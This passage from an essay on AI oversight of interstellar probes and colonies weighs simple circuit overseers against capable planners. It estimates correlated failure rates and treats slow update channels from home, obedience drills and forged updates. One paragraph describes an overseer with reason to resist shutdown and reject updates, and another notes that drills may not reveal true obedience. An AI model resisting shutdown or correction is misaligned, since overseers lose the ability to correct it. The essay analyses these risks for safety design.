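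How serious this is depends on what the overseer has to do. Heron's overseer could be a fixed circuit that controls the factory's power supply and the launch mechanism. It would need only a few rules, such as allowing no more than two offspring and no launch without a valid permission. Such a circuit has no plans or goals, so it couldn't conclude that disobeying would serve it better. It might break, and Heron might build a second factory that the circuit doesn't control, but the designers would be dealing with engineering problems rather than the overseer's motives.

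A nightwatchman can't be that simple, because it has to recognize a superweapon that nobody has built before and keep control of colonists who may have superintelligences of their own. It therefore needs a capable planner, which raises the same difficulties as building any corrigible agent. For example, an overseer that scored plans by how many disasters they prevented would have a reason to resist shutdown and to reject any update that lifted a prohibition.

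Two systems may still be safer than one. If the planner and the overseer each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail in only 0.01% of cases. If the overseer fails half the time when the planner does, perhaps because the same people trained both on similar data, both fail in 0.5% of cases. It also helps that the overseer can keep to a narrow task and doesn't benefit from surveying more stars. However, its failure would be worse than the planner's, because by design nothing in the colony is strong enough to remove it.

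The objection is largely right about an overseer for a colony, which has to be the most powerful system present. A mistake in its design leaves the colonists worse off than they would be with no overseer, unless somebody outside the colony can correct it. The objection is largely wrong about a single probe with a factory, such as Heron, because the overseer there is much simpler than what it controls.

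### What a slow update from home adds

A message that arrives once a century can't guide daily decisions, but it can bring a judgement that isn't a copy of the probes' own, which voting among them can't supply. People at home could study an overseer identical to those on board for decades and find a flaw that every copy had missed. If they found and fixed such shared flaws in time nine times out of ten, the 0.1% floor in the table would fall to about 0.01%.

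Home can also send a genuine order as a test, the one test that nobody on board can stage. It might order Heron to halt its factory, then reveal after a month that the halt was temporary. Heron couldn't distinguish this drill from a real recall by checking the signature. If Heron obeyed several such drills over the centuries, home would have some evidence that it would obey a recall, although a low-stakes drill can't show what Heron would do when it had more to lose.

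Whether a correction arrives in time depends on who finds the flaw first. If home finds it 10,000 years after the first launch, the correction takes about 92 years to reach the front, as in the earlier example. If a colony at the front finds it first and broadcasts a way to exploit it, neighbours five light-years away hear in five years. Home hears after about 91 years, and its correction takes about as long to travel back, reaching those neighbours more than 170 years too late. Forethought doesn't expect overseers to need updates about new physical dangers, because it thinks scientists will have discovered these before the expansion begins. A better reason to keep the channel open is that the overseers themselves may have errors that need correcting.

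The channel is also dangerous, because a thief who can rewrite the overseers' rules gains their decisive advantage over every colony. To reduce this risk, each overseer could wait 20 years before applying an update, while comparing it with the versions received by its neighbours within ten light-years. If two different updates had valid signatures and the same number, that would reveal a theft or a split at home, and the overseers could apply neither. Voting is more useful here than for deciding whether an update is wise, because the overseers, which are identical copies, need only report what they received.

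New prohibitions could also expire after a few centuries unless home renewed them, which would limit the lasting harm from a forged or foolish one. The original prohibitions would need to stay in force even if home stopped transmitting, so expiry would not protect against mistakes made before launch.

The expansion of the universe will eventually cut off communication with probes in distant galaxies. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that separated settlements could each preserve the founders' values and, if they ever met, resolve any differences by rules agreed in advance. But after the last update arrives, nobody outside can repair a flaw in the overseers. The people who send that update will have to decide whether to leave the overseers running or order them to switch themselves off.
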